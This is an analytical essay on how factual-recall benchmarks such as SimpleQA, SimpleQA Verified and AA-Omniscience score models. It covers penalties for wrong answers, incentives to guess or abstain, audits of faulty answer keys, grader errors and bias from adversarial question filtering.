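SimpleQA's original results show how much the ranking of models depends on the scoring rule. Wei and colleagues published the shares of correct and incorrect answers, so anyone can recalculate the scores with a penalty for wrong answers. The scores below are in points per 100 questions. The models are long out of date.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | F-score | Error costs 1 | Error costs 9 |
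|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 42.7 | 48.1 | 44.8 | −5.4 | −390.2 |
| GPT-4o | 38.2 | 60.8 | 38.4 | −22.6 | −509.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 28.9 | 36.1 | 35.0 | −7.2 | −296.0 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 5.7 | 19.3 | 9.2 | −13.6 | −168.0 |

GPT-4o has a higher F-score than Claude 3.5 Sonnet but scores more than 15 points lower when each wrong answer is penalized one point. Claude 3.5 Sonnet moves ahead once the penalty exceeds about 0.38 points. With a penalty of 9, the best of the eight models that Wei and colleagues tested is Claude 3 Sonnet, which answered only 5.7% of the questions correctly but abstained on 75%.

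A program that abstained on every question would score zero under any penalty, and with a penalty of 1 it would have outscored all eight models. This is partly because the questions are hard. At that penalty, a model that always answers has a net score of twice its accuracy minus 100, so it needs an accuracy above 50% to score above zero.

Under the same formula, a one-point penalty doubles the effect of selection bias on a model that always answers. If filtering lowers such a model's accuracy by 20 points, it lowers its net score by 40. This affects the comparison between GPT-4o and Claude, because OpenAI selected the questions against its own models. GPT-4o answered 99% of the questions, so the 15.4-point gap would disappear if the selection had lowered its accuracy by 7.7 points more than it lowered Claude's. Nobody has measured this effect on SimpleQA, but a 7.7-point difference is not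 implausible. Wei and colleagues also don't mention telling the models that errors would count against them, and GPT-4o might have abstained more often if told.

### The argument that leaderboards reward guessing

In Wei and colleagues' results, two small OpenAI models had almost the same accuracy, 8.6% for GPT-4o mini and 8.1% for o1-mini. GPT-4o mini answered 90.5% of the questions incorrectly, while o1-mini answered 63.4% incorrectly and abstained on 28.5%. A leaderboard based only on accuracy ranks GPT-4o mini slightly higher, even though most people would rather use the model that is wrong less often.

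*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that this kind of ranking is a main reason hallucinations persist. It divides the problem between pretraining, when a model learns to imitate a large body of text, and post-training, when developers adjust its behaviour, often to reduce hallucinations.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" explains errors from pretraining by comparing writing a valid statement with judging whether a given statement is valid. A model that writes only valid statements could also be used to recognise them, so writing is at least as hard as judging. The paper proves that a model's rate of false statements is at least about twice its error rate on the judging task, minus correction terms that are small in the main cases it considers. Judging is hardest for facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training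 text appear only once, we should expect a model fresh from pretraining to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no errors. Many of SimpleQA's questions ask for such isolated dates and names.

Post-training could teach the model to say "I don't know" in these cases, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. Suppose model A abstains whenever it is unsure and never states a falsehood, and model B is the same except that it guesses when unsure. B will score higher on any test that gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for anything else, because some of its guesses will be right. Developers who use such tests to choose between models will end up with B.

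Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine, including Humanity's Last Exam, grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, has a model grade answers on a ten-point scale, but they think it may still rate "I don't know" below a fair answer containing a hallucination. They don't think more hallucination tests would help much, because a developer could do well on one by training its model to abstain but would then lose points on most other benchmarks.

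They propose changing the main benchmarks instead, by stating a confidence target t with each question. The instructions would tell the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, because an error loses t / (1 − t) points. This is the penalty formula solved for p, so a target of 50% means a penalty of 1 and a target of 90% means a penalty of 9. For 75% they give a penalty of 2, but their formula gives 3. Some exams for people work similarly, including earlier versions of the American SAT and India's JEE, the entrance exam for engineering colleges.

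Kalai and colleagues accept that any value of t is arbitrary, since the harm from an error depends on who is asking and why, but they argue that the value is still fair if the model is given it. A single model could then be the best at every value of t by answering more questions when t is low and fewer when it is high. If t is hidden, no model can be the best at every value unless it is always right.

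Stating the target only helps if the model can tell what it knows. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. They suggest testing models at several targets to see whether their error rates change as they should, but do not say whether existing models would pass.

The incentive to guess follows from the arithmetic of the scoring rule, but the claim that it causes today's hallucinations has weaker support. Kalai and colleagues did not compare otherwise identical models trained under different scoring rules, so they show that developers have a reason to train models to guess, but not how much that reason affects the models' behaviour. They also acknowledge that three grades are a simplification, since some errors are worse than others and a model can express doubt in many ways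 besides abstaining. Web search doesn't remove the incentive, because a right-or-wrong test still rewards a guess when the search finds nothing.

### Epoch AI's instruction to guess

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, runs SimpleQA Verified and reports plain accuracy, which it finds easier to interpret than Google's F-score. In August 2026 it began asking models not to abstain. According to Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified*, every question now comes with a short instruction that begins "This is a guessing game, not a test." Epoch AI also tells models that errors carry no penalty and asks for a single best guess.

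Epoch AI made the change on the advice of Generality Labs, and the two developed the instruction together. To choose the wording, Epoch AI ran 12 models on all 1,000 questions with each of nine candidate instructions and with no instruction. Without an instruction, Claude Haiku 4.5 abstained on 82% of the questions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 64% and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 2%. With the chosen instruction, average abstention fell from 15% to under 1% across the models that Epoch AI re-evaluated. Epoch AI then retired the scores it had measured without the instruction.

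These figures strongly support the change if the aim is to compare models' knowledge. A model that abstains on 82% of the questions cannot have an accuracy above 18%, however many answers it has stored. At 64%, the limit is 36%. The old accuracy figures for such models reflected how often they answered at least as much as their knowledge. Epoch AI also uses the scores in its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one measure of ability, and frequent abstention would distort that measure.

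The instruction also makes the choice between accuracy and F-score almost irrelevant, as it already was for GPT-4o, which rarely abstained.

However, the test no longer measures whether models know what they know, which Wei and colleagues designed SimpleQA partly to do. A model that would normally abstain when unsure and one that would normally invent answers now both guess. If they know the same facts, they get about the same score, although the second would mislead its users far more often. Forced guesses are also sometimes right by luck, which should matter little when the answer is an exact date but could matter more when only a few places or people are plausible.

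Epoch AI tells the model the scoring rule, much as Kalai and colleagues recommend, and sets the confidence target at zero, so the model is meant to answer however unsure it is. A guess made under that instruction isn't a sign of dishonesty, and the error rate doesn't measure how often the model hallucinates in ordinary use.

The abstention rates also suggest that Kalai and colleagues' explanation is at most partial. Anthropic and Google face largely the same public leaderboards, yet two of Anthropic's models abstained on most of the questions and Google's model hardly ever did. Developers can evidently train models to abstain even though the leaderboards reward guessing.

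Epoch AI's account doesn't give accuracy before and after the change, or the share of the new guesses that were right. Without those figures, it's unclear how many of the skipped questions the model could have answered correctly. Abstaining would have lowered Claude Haiku 4.5's old score by about 4 points if it were right on 5% of the questions it used to skip, and by about 25 points if it were right on 30%.

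Researchers can test knowledge and self-knowledge together by asking a model for its best guess and its confidence in that guess, as Wei and colleagues did. They can then count every answer below a chosen confidence as an abstention and calculate the score for any penalty for wrong answers, without asking the questions again. However, a model's stated confidence may not predict when it would really abstain.

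### AA-Omniscience

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, built a benchmark around the penalty for errors. In *AA-Omniscience*, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) describe its 6,000 short-answer questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, the sciences and the humanities. They wanted questions that matter to people at work, and avoided what they call trivia. One question is about the heating value of coal coke, and another is about which county contains the farm at issue in a 1963 Arkansas court case.

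An automated system based on GPT-5 wrote the questions from published sources, then revised or removed those that were ambiguous or relied too much on the source text. For example, it narrowed a question about which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law by specifying the court and the year. Jackson and colleagues also tested every question on models from many leading developers and used the results to make the set hard enough. This is adversarial filtering, but they don't say which models they used or how many had to fail, so an outsider can't estimate the bias. They warn that the wording may favor GPT-5 and related models, since GPT-5 wrote it. The difficulty filter would put any model used in it at a disadvantage.

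Models answer without search or other tools. The prompt tells them that admitting they don't know is better than giving a wrong answer, but it doesn't state the penalty. A grader then sorts the responses into four groups: correct, partially correct, incorrect and not attempted. The main score is

100 × (correct − incorrect) / all questions

An error subtracts as much from the score as a correct answer adds, and partial answers and abstentions count as zero. Answering raises the expected score when the chance of being right exceeds the chance of being wrong. If every answer is either right or wrong, the chance of being right must exceed 50%.

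AA-Omniscience's grader also takes hedging into account, unlike SimpleQA's. One of its worked examples asks who first proposed a thought experiment in philosophy. The model responds that it doesn't know but that it could be either of two people, one of whom is right, and the grader marks the response as not attempted. A doubtful guess therefore carries no penalty on AA-Omniscience if the model clearly says that it doesn't know the answer.

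When Jackson and colleagues launched the benchmark, only three of 36 models scored above zero. Claude 4.1 Opus came first with 4.8, although its accuracy of 36% was lower than the 39% of Grok 4 and GPT-5. They point out that a model that refused every question would have come fourth, the same weakness that SimpleQA's results show under a penalty. Every model tested attempted at least 42% of the questions. They suggest that a future version could deduct half a point for an error, which would lower the threshold for answering from 50% to 33%. A model that refused every question would still score zero, but more of the others would score above it.

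Artificial Analysis also publishes a hallucination rate, which is the share of wrong answers among all the questions that the model did not answer correctly, including those on which it abstained. In April 2026, The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 tops benchmarks but still hallucinates frequently* reported a rate of 86% for GPT-5.5, against 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 36% for Claude Opus 4.7. GPT-5.5 answered 57% of the questions correctly and gave wrong answers to 86% of the remaining 43%, so it was wrong on about 37% of all questions, not 86%. This gave it a score of 20. According to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard, it had the highest accuracy of any model but came third, behind Gemini with 33 and Claude with 26.

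In October 2026 Artificial Analysis launched version 1.1, with 3,000 questions. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, dropped the 600 it had previously published, added new ones and corrected those that were ambiguous or contained errors. Most models score lower on version 1.1 because removing the easy questions filtered the set again, and their scores can't be compared directly with the old ones.

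The most accurate model is not first on the new version either. On 1 November 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy on Artificial Analysis's *AA-Omniscience v1.1* leaderboard, at 68%, but its net score of 46 put it third, behind Gemini 4 Carbon with 54 and Claude Opus 5.5 with 48. Google had released Carbon only to selected users, according to Artificial Analysis's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). The order may not last, as PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reported in November that a newer Claude model, Fable 5.2, had overtaken Carbon on Artificial Analysis's overall index.

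Carbon was ahead because it made less than a quarter as many errors as Fable 5.1, although it answered fewer questions correctly. Fable 5.1's net score of 46 at 68% accuracy means that it was wrong on about 22% of the questions. Carbon's net score of 54 and hallucination rate of 11% together imply that it was right on about 59% and wrong on about 5%. Avoiding errors isn't enough by itself to score well. Gemini 4 Argon, another Google model, had the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, but was not among the top three on the net score.

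Carbon's lead over Fable 5.1 depends on the size of the penalty. With the half-point penalty for errors that Jackson and colleagues suggested, Fable 5.1 would score about 57 and Carbon about 56, which is too close to rank them from rounded figures. Users might reasonably prefer Fable 5.1 if they can easily check answers and Carbon if they can't.

Artificial Analysis's overall Intelligence Index uses accuracy, weighted at 10%, and one minus the hallucination rate, weighted at 5%, instead of the net score. A model can therefore lose points by answering a question correctly instead of abstaining. The correct answer raises its accuracy, but it also raises its hallucination rate, because the model's errors become a larger share of the questions it didn't answer correctly. On Fable 5.1's rounded figures, replacing abstentions with correct answers on 1% of the questions would lower the two measures'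 combined contribution to its index score from 8.36 to 8.35 points out of 15.

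## What audits of the answer keys found

All of these scoring rules assume that the answer key is right. When it is wrong, a model that knows the fact gets the same grade as one that made something up. Selecting questions that models got wrong tends to raise the share with errors in the key, so SimpleQA needs more checking than an ordinary quiz. OpenAI checked a sample of the questions when it released the benchmark, and Google reviewed many of them again while building SimpleQA Verified.

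### OpenAI's check with a third trainer

Two trainers had agreed on every answer in the finished set. OpenAI then picked 1,000 questions at random and asked a third trainer to answer them. ChatGPT compared the new answers with the key and marked 56 of them (5.6%) as incorrect. Wei and colleagues read all 56 and found four causes of the mismatches.

| Why the answer counted as incorrect | Questions |
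|---|---|
| The grader rejected a right answer | 15 |
| The third trainer gave only part of the answer | 7 |
| The third trainer contradicted their own source | 6 |
| The question or its key had a real defect | 28 |

The estimate that around 3% of the benchmark is faulty comes from the 28 real defects, which make up 2.8% of the sample. At that rate, about 121 of the full set's 4,326 questions would be faulty. Given sampling error alone, the true rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 4%.

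Wei and colleagues list the most common defects but don't count them separately. Some questions were ambiguous, such as one that asked for the distance between two cities without specifying driving or flying. For others, reputable sources disagreed, as History.com and Wikipedia do on the date Richard Nixon retired from the US Naval Reserve. Others had more than one right answer, such as a question about the year John Lennon's psychedelic Rolls-Royce was shown at the Pacific National Exhibition, which displayed it in both 2014 and 2015. In most of these cases, the key gives one of several defensible answers.

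The check could find a defect only if the third trainer's answer differed from the key. Wei and colleagues describe no review of the other 944 questions. If all three trainers relied on the same mistaken web page, the check would miss the error. This could easily happen, because Wikipedia was by far the most common source, followed by Fandom, which hosts fan-written encyclopedias, with 410 questions. The check can also miss questions with two right answers. If the third trainer was equally likely to answer 2014 or 2015, the check would catch the Lennon question only half the time. The estimate also assumes that the grader never accepted a wrong answer.

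An auditor can measure how many errors a checker misses by including some items already known to be wrong. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) did this with picture labels. Its annotator never rejected a correct label but accepted 29% of the wrong ones. Allowing for these misses raised the estimated share of wrong labels in ImageNet-Hard, a collection of images that image classifiers get wrong, from about 36% to 44%. OpenAI reports no such test of its third trainer. If the trainer also missed 29% of defects, the true defect rate in SimpleQA would be 3.9% instead of 2.8%, and if the trainer missed half, it would be 5.6%. These figures are only illustrations, because checking a date on the web is a different task from labelling a picture, but they suggest that 3% is more likely to be too low than too high.

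### What Google removed

Google's cleaned version of SimpleQA has 1,000 questions. Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) did the cleaning themselves. In *SimpleQA Verified*, they report how many questions were left after each stage and the F-score on those questions of Gemini 2.5 Pro, then Google's strongest model.

| Stage | Questions removed | Questions left | Gemini 2.5 Pro's F-score |
|---|---|---|---|
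| Original SimpleQA | – | 4,326 | 55.1 |
| One question per source page | 1,231 | 3,095 | 54.3 |
| Questions with similar meaning | 224 | 2,871 | 54.4 |
| Questions with similar wording | 207 | 2,664 | 54.4 |
| Web publishers' crawling rules | 809 | 1,855 | 55.0 |
| Balance of answer types and topics | 637 | 1,218 | 54.0 |
| Conflicting sources, other answers | 101 | 1,117 | 56.1 |
| Conflicting sources, numeric answers | 44 | 1,073 | 56.5 |
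| Acceptable ranges for numbers | 0 | 1,073 | 58.4 |
| Easy questions | 73 | 1,000 | 55.6 |

Google removed 3,326 questions, but only 145 of them, about 4%, because their sources conflicted. It removed most of the others because they were repetitive, belonged to an overrepresented category or came from a website that restricts AI training. The size of the cut is therefore weak evidence of how many of SimpleQA's keys are wrong.

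Haas and colleagues cut the most questions with a rule that no two could share a reference page, which was meant to keep one question writer's interests from weighing too heavily in the test. They then used a model to turn each question into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and dropped questions whose embeddings were too close together.

One group of near-duplicates contained 119 questions about the founding dates of Colombian municipalities, such as Motavita and Turbo. Haas and colleagues also searched for questions that shared words and reviewed the closest matches by hand. They found eight questions about the codes of Indian transport offices and seven about episodes of the cartoon *South Park*.

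Repetition gives some facts too much weight, though it isn't an error. The Colombian questions made up 2.75% of SimpleQA, so a model that had learned one good list of founding dates could have gained almost three percentage points. Haas and colleagues attribute the repetition to the question writers' incentives. Under OpenAI's selection rule, a writer who found a subject that reliably produced wrong answers had good reason to keep writing about it. This explanation is plausible but hard to confirm, because OpenAI did not publish which writer wrote which question.

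Haas and colleagues removed another 809 questions because the publishers of their reference pages had restricted Google, OpenAI or Anthropic through robots.txt, a file websites can use to tell AI developers not to train on their pages. This makes the test fairer to developers that respect these rules, since some of SimpleQA's facts may appear on only a few websites. But the restrictions have nothing to do with whether the answers are right, and people will still ask models about facts from those sites.

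Finally, Haas and colleagues evened out the types of answer and, as a secondary aim, the topics. They were concerned that a model with one weakness, such as handling dates, would lose too many points. Dates fell from 32.8% of the answers to 22%, according to Epoch AI, while numbers rose from 15.3% to 19% and places from 9.9% to 15%. Science and technology fell from about 20% of the questions to 16%.

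Together, these stages removed 3,108 questions but lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score by only 1.1 points. Their effects on the score could have cancelled out, because Haas and colleagues generally favored harder questions when choosing among similar ones.

### Conflicting sources

Haas and colleagues looked for conflicts in the remaining 1,218 questions by comparing the original reference pages with answers from several models that could search the web. They removed 101 questions with non-numeric answers because the question was clearly ambiguous or the sources gave more than one distinct answer. For questions with numeric answers, they used a model that could run code to check whether the sources were within 5% of OpenAI's answer, and removed 44 that failed. They kept some other questions and corrected their answer keys, but don't say how many.

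The 145 removals are 11.9% of the 1,218 questions, about four times OpenAI's estimate of 3%. This doesn't refute the estimate, partly because Google searched more widely for defects. Both reviews counted ambiguous questions as well as wrong keys, but OpenAI counted a defect only when a third person gave a different answer and had a good reason for it. Google could remove a question if any of several models and web pages pointed to another answer, even if most people would have found the answer in the key.

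Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores suggest that many of the removed questions had disputed answers rather than plainly wrong ones. It answered about 658 of the 1,218 questions correctly before the removals and about 606 of the 1,073 afterwards, so it must have matched the key on at least a third of the removed questions. A model should rarely match a false answer unless it learned the same one in training.

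The 1,218 questions were also not a random sample, because Haas and colleagues favoured questions that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet all answered incorrectly. All three models are more likely to be marked wrong on a question with a faulty key. Zhang acknowledges the same limitation in his corrections to MMLongBench-Doc.

But selection for difficulty probably can't explain the whole difference. If 2.8% of the original questions were faulty, that is about 121 questions. The crawling rules removed 30% of the questions they applied to, apparently without regard to difficulty, which would leave about 84 faulty ones. Even if all of them passed the other stages, they would make up only 7% of the 1,218. If the original rate was 4%, the top of the range for OpenAI's sample, the share would be just under 10%. The rest must come from Google's broader definition of a conflict, from defects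 that OpenAI's third trainer missed, or from both.

The two figures are therefore compatible, but they measure different things. OpenAI's 3% is a rough estimate of how often another careful person would find a real problem. A determined search would probably find a second defensible answer for more than 3% of SimpleQA questions, though the 11.9% figure probably overstates the share for the original set.

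### Acceptable ranges for numbers

The original grader's rule on significant figures could be harsh. For a question about the exact number of visitors to Edinburgh Castle in 2018, the answer key gives 2,111,578. A model answered 2,111,532, which is 46 too few, and the grader marked it incorrect.

Haas and colleagues replaced this rule with an acceptable range in each key that needed one. They classified 201 numeric answers and required an exact match for 89, mostly small counts and fixed values such as mathematical constants. They allowed an error of about 1% for 84 medium-sized quantities and about 5% for 12 very large ones. For the Edinburgh Castle question, any answer between 2,006,000 and 2,217,157 is now correct. The other 16 answers were codes, identifiers or clear data errors, and got no range. They don't say how many were data errors.

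This change raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 56.5 to 58.4 without removing any questions. Across the 1,073 questions, that is about 20 more correct answers, or roughly one for every ten numeric questions. Gemini's score had now risen 4.4 points since the start of the source review. Removing easy questions then lowered it to 55.6, almost exactly its score on the original SimpleQA.

The ranges correct some clearly unreasonable grades, but they also make the test slightly easier in a way that has little to do with faulty keys. A model can now get full credit for a rough figure of 2.1 million visitors to Edinburgh Castle, although the question asks for an exact number. A range can also hide a real mistake. The key for the length of the 1989 Cape Town Cycle Tour is 105 km, and the new range accepts 103 km. If the organisers measured the course at 105 km, an answer of 103 km is wrong but now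 gets the same grade as the correct one.

### Grader errors

In a grader error, the answer key is correct but the grader misjudges whether the response agrees with it. These errors have to be fixed separately from errors in the key.

OpenAI's check with the third trainer gives one estimate of how common grader errors are. The grader wrongly rejected 15 of the trainer's answers and accepted 944. If all 944 were right, the grader rejected about 1.6% of the right answers. For a model that answers 38% of the questions correctly, as GPT-4o did, the same rate would lower the score by about 0.6 points. But the rate could be higher for models, because they often write longer and more hedged responses than a person who has looked up a date.

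String matching can do much worse. In *What Does Your Short-Answer VQA Score Actually Measure?*, Ye, Niu and colleagues (2026) used a language model to recheck more than 37,000 answers that the official scoring had marked wrong on tests with short questions about images. On one test, ST-VQA, 28% to 48% of the answers marked wrong were acceptable, depending on the model. One model lost the point for "Air France" because the key spelled it "Airfrance". The problem nearly disappeared on a set of machine-written questions about charts, where most answers are numbers and the scoring allows an error of 5%.

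Haas and colleagues looked for grader errors on SimpleQA Verified by grading each response ten times. They used OpenAI's original instructions but made the grader's output more random by setting its temperature to 2.0. They then read the responses whose ten grades varied most and found several recurring patterns.

- The model gave the right answer but added other information or corrected the question. Asked who governed Assam from February to May 1949, one model correctly named Sri Prakasa but added that he stayed in office until May 1950.
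- The model gave an approximate number. One question asks how many stars the astronomer Annie Jump Cannon could classify per hour by 1913. The key says 200, and a model answered 180, based on three per minute.
- The model said that the information did not exist or was hard to find. Asked for the full name of a Colombian footballer called Juan Guzmán, one model said it could find no such player in the major databases.
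- The model avoided a direct answer. Asked how many years a character in the series *Severance* had worked in his department, one model said that the programme never gives an exact number. The key says seven.

The ten grades differed on whether the answer was right in the first two patterns, and on whether the model had attempted an answer in the others.

The test was a good way to find unclear instructions, but it doesn't give an error rate. The high temperature made the grader less consistent than it would be in normal use, and a mistake the grader makes all ten times shows up as agreement. Haas and colleagues also don't report how many grades changed under their new instructions.

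Under the revised instructions, the grader should judge only the part of the response that directly answers the question and ignore additional information unless it contradicts the key. If a model mentions several candidates, the grader should judge the one it settles on. If it never settles on one, the response counts as not attempted, so a model can't earn a point by listing guesses until one is right. The instructions also include more examples of evasive responses that should count as not attempted. For example, "I cannot find any information" is not an attempt to answer how many children Barack Obama has, while saying he has none is incorrect.

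Ko, Chae and colleagues (2025), however, thought that SimpleQA's original grader marked evasive responses as "not attempted" too readily. They made the grading instructions stricter for *KoSimpleQA*, a set of 938 questions about Korean culture based on SimpleQA's design. A vague response, or a claim that no record exists when one does, now counts as incorrect, and only an explicit refusal or admission of ignorance counts as not attempted.

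Grading a response as incorrect rather than not attempted doesn't affect accuracy, but it does affect every measure that treats errors and abstentions differently. Suppose a model answers 30 questions out of 100 correctly and 50 incorrectly, and evades or declines the other 20. If 10 of those 20 responses falsely claim that no record exists, counting them as incorrect lowers the model's F-score from 33.3 to 31.6 and its accuracy when attempted from 37.5% to 33.3%. Ko and colleagues have a good case for counting such claims as incorrect, because a user could come away with a false belief. "I can't find it" is closer to an honest abstention, although a model without search hasn't looked for anything.

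### Google's role in the cleaning

On the cleaned test, Gemini 2.5 Pro came first with an F-score of 55.6, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5 with 52.3. Google, which develops Gemini, also decided which questions and answers to keep.

The published results give little reason to think that this put Gemini ahead. Gemini already led on the original SimpleQA, and its lead over GPT-5 shrank from 4.6 to 3.3 points on the cleaned version. Haas and colleagues graded both sets with an OpenAI model, GPT-4.1. They also used Gemini 2.0 Flash, an earlier Google model, to help identify hard questions, which should lower the scores of related Gemini models if it has any effect.

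A smaller bias is harder to rule out. Haas and colleagues report scores at each stage only for Gemini 2.5 Pro, so readers can't tell whether the repairs that raised its score by 4.4 points helped GPT-5 as much. They also don't name the search-equipped models that helped them find conflicts. If these included Gemini with Google's search engine, the review may have favoured keys that agree with sources Gemini also learned from. Scores for several models at each stage and a reason for each removal would largely settle this. Zhang released a record of each of his corrections, with reasons for all except 13. Haas and colleagues don't mention a similar record.

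### Independent audits

As of November 2026, nobody outside OpenAI and Google appears to have published an audit of the answer key for SimpleQA or SimpleQA Verified, though a small review may have gone unnoticed. There also seems to be no published list of defects that remained after Google's cleaning. Neither set seems to have had outside scrutiny like that of Humanity's Last Exam, where reviewers found and corrected faulty answers. Both estimates of SimpleQA's defects therefore come from companies with an interest in the result. Epoch AI lets readers inspect each SimpleQA Verified question with the models' answers and grades, but it doesn't report checking the key.

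Haas and colleagues say that models score nearly perfectly on SimpleQA Verified when they can use tools such as search. This indirectly suggests that few wrong keys remain, because such scores would be difficult if many keys contradicted the web. However, they had already used models with search to decide which questions to remove, which caused some of this agreement.

An outsider could also look for faulty keys without researching every question. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, used the answers of 114 models to find suspicious keys in seven other benchmarks, all of which ask models to choose between given answers. Stronger models should match a key more often than weaker ones if it is right, and less often if it is wrong. For each question, they compared two curves, one on which an extremely strong model always matches the key and one on which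 it never does, and flagged the question if the second fitted better.

Of the 200 most strongly flagged questions, 95% had wrong keys, according to labels GPT-5.4 assigned using several other models' judgements. A simpler method, ranking questions by how many of the ten strongest models disagreed with the key, reached 91.5%. Both methods need only a record of which models matched the key on each question, which Epoch AI's runs could supply for SimpleQA Verified.

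The same data could help detect contamination, because a model that has memorised a benchmark's answers should reproduce its mistakes. In Land and Bikel's study, one reward model (a model that scores other models' responses) agreed with the wrong keys 78% of the time, compared with 38% for similar models. Epoch AI suspects that Alibaba's Qwen3-Max-Instruct is contaminated on SimpleQA Verified, and measuring how often it agrees with faulty keys would be one way to test this.

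Such a search would still miss some errors. If Wikipedia gives a wrong date and both the key and the strongest models follow it, the models' answers will match the key and the question will look sound. Finding these errors requires checking the original records, which neither OpenAI nor Google reports doing systematically.

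## Comparisons of filtered and unfiltered question sets

To measure how a filter changes scores, researchers have to test the same models on questions chosen with and without it. An audit can show whether the questions have sound answers, but it can't measure this effect. The probability calculations predict that a filter will lower most models' scores, with the largest drop for the model used for filtering. A controlled experiment from 2021 tested this prediction directly. The evidence for SimpleQA and its successors is less direct because their makers either never published the rejected questions or changed other things at the same time.

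### An experiment from 2021

Phang and colleagues used 18 language models with between 45 million and 1.5 billion parameters, which are now mainly of historical interest. Each model had to be trained on examples of a task before it could do the task.

Phang and colleagues used four existing tests. In MNLI and SNLI, a model must decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Cosmos QA and SocialIQA are multiple-choice tests of common sense. The researchers used each of the 18 models in turn as the filter model, removing the examples that were easy for it with the AFLite algorithm, and then tested all 18 on the filtered sets. They trained separate copies of each model for filtering and testing, so any extra drop in that model's score came from the starting model the copies shared and not from one copy's particular mistakes.

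Filtering made the tests harder for most models, and stronger filter models generally made them harder still. Most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full MNLI set. On the set filtered with the strongest model, a version of DeBERTa, no model scored above 45%, compared with about 33% for guessing. Scores fell less on the two commonsense tests.

The ranking of the models also changed with the choice of filter model. Phang and colleagues suggest that filtered sets may be unreliable for comparing models, or that the rankings may have changed only because the scores were close together. On MNLI and SNLI, the strongest filters pushed all the scores into a range of about ten points, where a few lucky answers can move a model several places. On the commonsense tests, where most scores stayed well above chance, stronger models still tended to rank higher.

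Models did worst when Phang and colleagues filtered the test with another copy of the same model. Nearly all of them then fell several places in the ranking, and none rose. Luck could explain part of the drop for the top models, since the leading model can only move down. But models in the middle could have moved either way, and they fell too. This is good evidence that filtering lowers the filter model's score more than other models' scores, at least for this kind of model and filtering algorithm.

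Adversarially collected data showed signs of the same effect. In the second and third rounds of ANLI, another set of sentence pairs, people wrote examples to defeat the model RoBERTa-Large. Most models scored at about chance on those rounds, but RoBERTa-Large scored markedly below it. Phang and colleagues draw no strong conclusion because they could check only two models used this way.

They advise researchers to test many models on a filtered set and not to judge its difficulty by the filter model's score. They also suggest combining several filter models to spread the harm across them. Combining filters would not reduce labellers' disagreement about the examples that remain. Labellers agreed with the accepted label 88.5% of the time on average on the full MNLI set, but only 73.2% of the time on the examples left by the strongest filter.

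### Filters built with newer models

In his experiment with the Ukrainian judges' exam, Ovcharov filtered the questions with a weaker model than GPT-5.6. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored below chance on the questions that the filter kept, but GPT-5.6, which was not used in the filtering, answered 51.5% of them correctly from the options alone.

Filtering with Haiku removed many questions whose options gave the answer away. On a sample of the rejected questions, eleven of twelve other models scored between 51.8% and 78.9%. On the questions that remained, most models did little better than chance after Ovcharov adjusted for their tendency to favour certain answer positions. Of the 18 models he tested that were not used for filtering, only four still scored well above chance, including GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The filter therefore worked for most models but not for the strongest. Short-answer benchmarks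 test recall, which is a different task from spotting a plausible option, but a question that a weak model gets wrong may likewise be easy for a stronger one.

Some recent benchmarks use several filter models. *ProactiveBench* (2026), a test for models that handle images as well as text, uses 22 models from 10 families. It drops a question if at least six of them answer it correctly on the first turn, so the selection doesn't depend on any single model. But the models it ranks include the ones used for filtering.

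*ARCH-B* (2026) generated 2,200 questions, tested them on four models from different developers, and kept for human review the 1,013 (46%) that at most two models answered correctly. All four models failed only 147 of these, so a rule requiring every model to fail would have kept 7% of the original questions. According to *ARCH-B*, a question that all four models miss may be difficult, but it may also be ambiguous or invalid.

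### Claude's scores on SimpleQA

Wei and colleagues checked SimpleQA for bias against OpenAI's models by testing Anthropic's Claude models, which also scored low. They concluded that the benchmark is probably difficult for leading models in general.

The published SimpleQA scores, 38.2% for GPT-4o and 28.9% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, rule out an extreme case in which the questions exploit some quirk of GPT-4 and a competitor with similar knowledge answers most of them. They are much weaker evidence against a bias of five or ten points. If GPT-4o would have scored 48% on unfiltered questions and Claude 29%, a filter that lowered GPT-4o's score by ten points and left Claude's unchanged would have produced almost exactly the published results.

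Claude's accuracy was also lower because it often declined to answer. It would have scored higher than GPT-4o if it had correctly answered about 27% of the questions it skipped. On the questions it attempted, Claude was right more often than GPT-4o. That difference could come from a filter biased against GPT-4o or from Claude skipping the questions that were hardest for it.

A better check would compare the two models' scores on SimpleQA with their scores on questions that SimpleQA's writers wrote without seeing any model's answers. OpenAI has not published such a set.

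### How SimpleQA Verified chose harder questions

Google's cleaned version comes closer to testing filter bias, because Google reported scores on both the original and the cleaned set. Haas and colleagues used GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet as filters to choose among SimpleQA's questions. When several questions shared a source page, they picked at random from those that all three models had answered incorrectly, or from the whole group if there were none. They also favoured difficult questions when they removed near-duplicates and balanced the answer types.

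Suppose GPT-4o had correctly answered one of two questions about the same page, and all three models had missed the other. The rule would always keep the question that all three missed. GPT-4o would then score lower than if the other question had been kept, and a model that could answer only the kept question would score higher.

In the last step, unlike the earlier ones, Haas and colleagues removed questions because all three models had answered them correctly. They cut 73 of the remaining 1,073 questions, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's F-score fell from 58.4 to 55.6.

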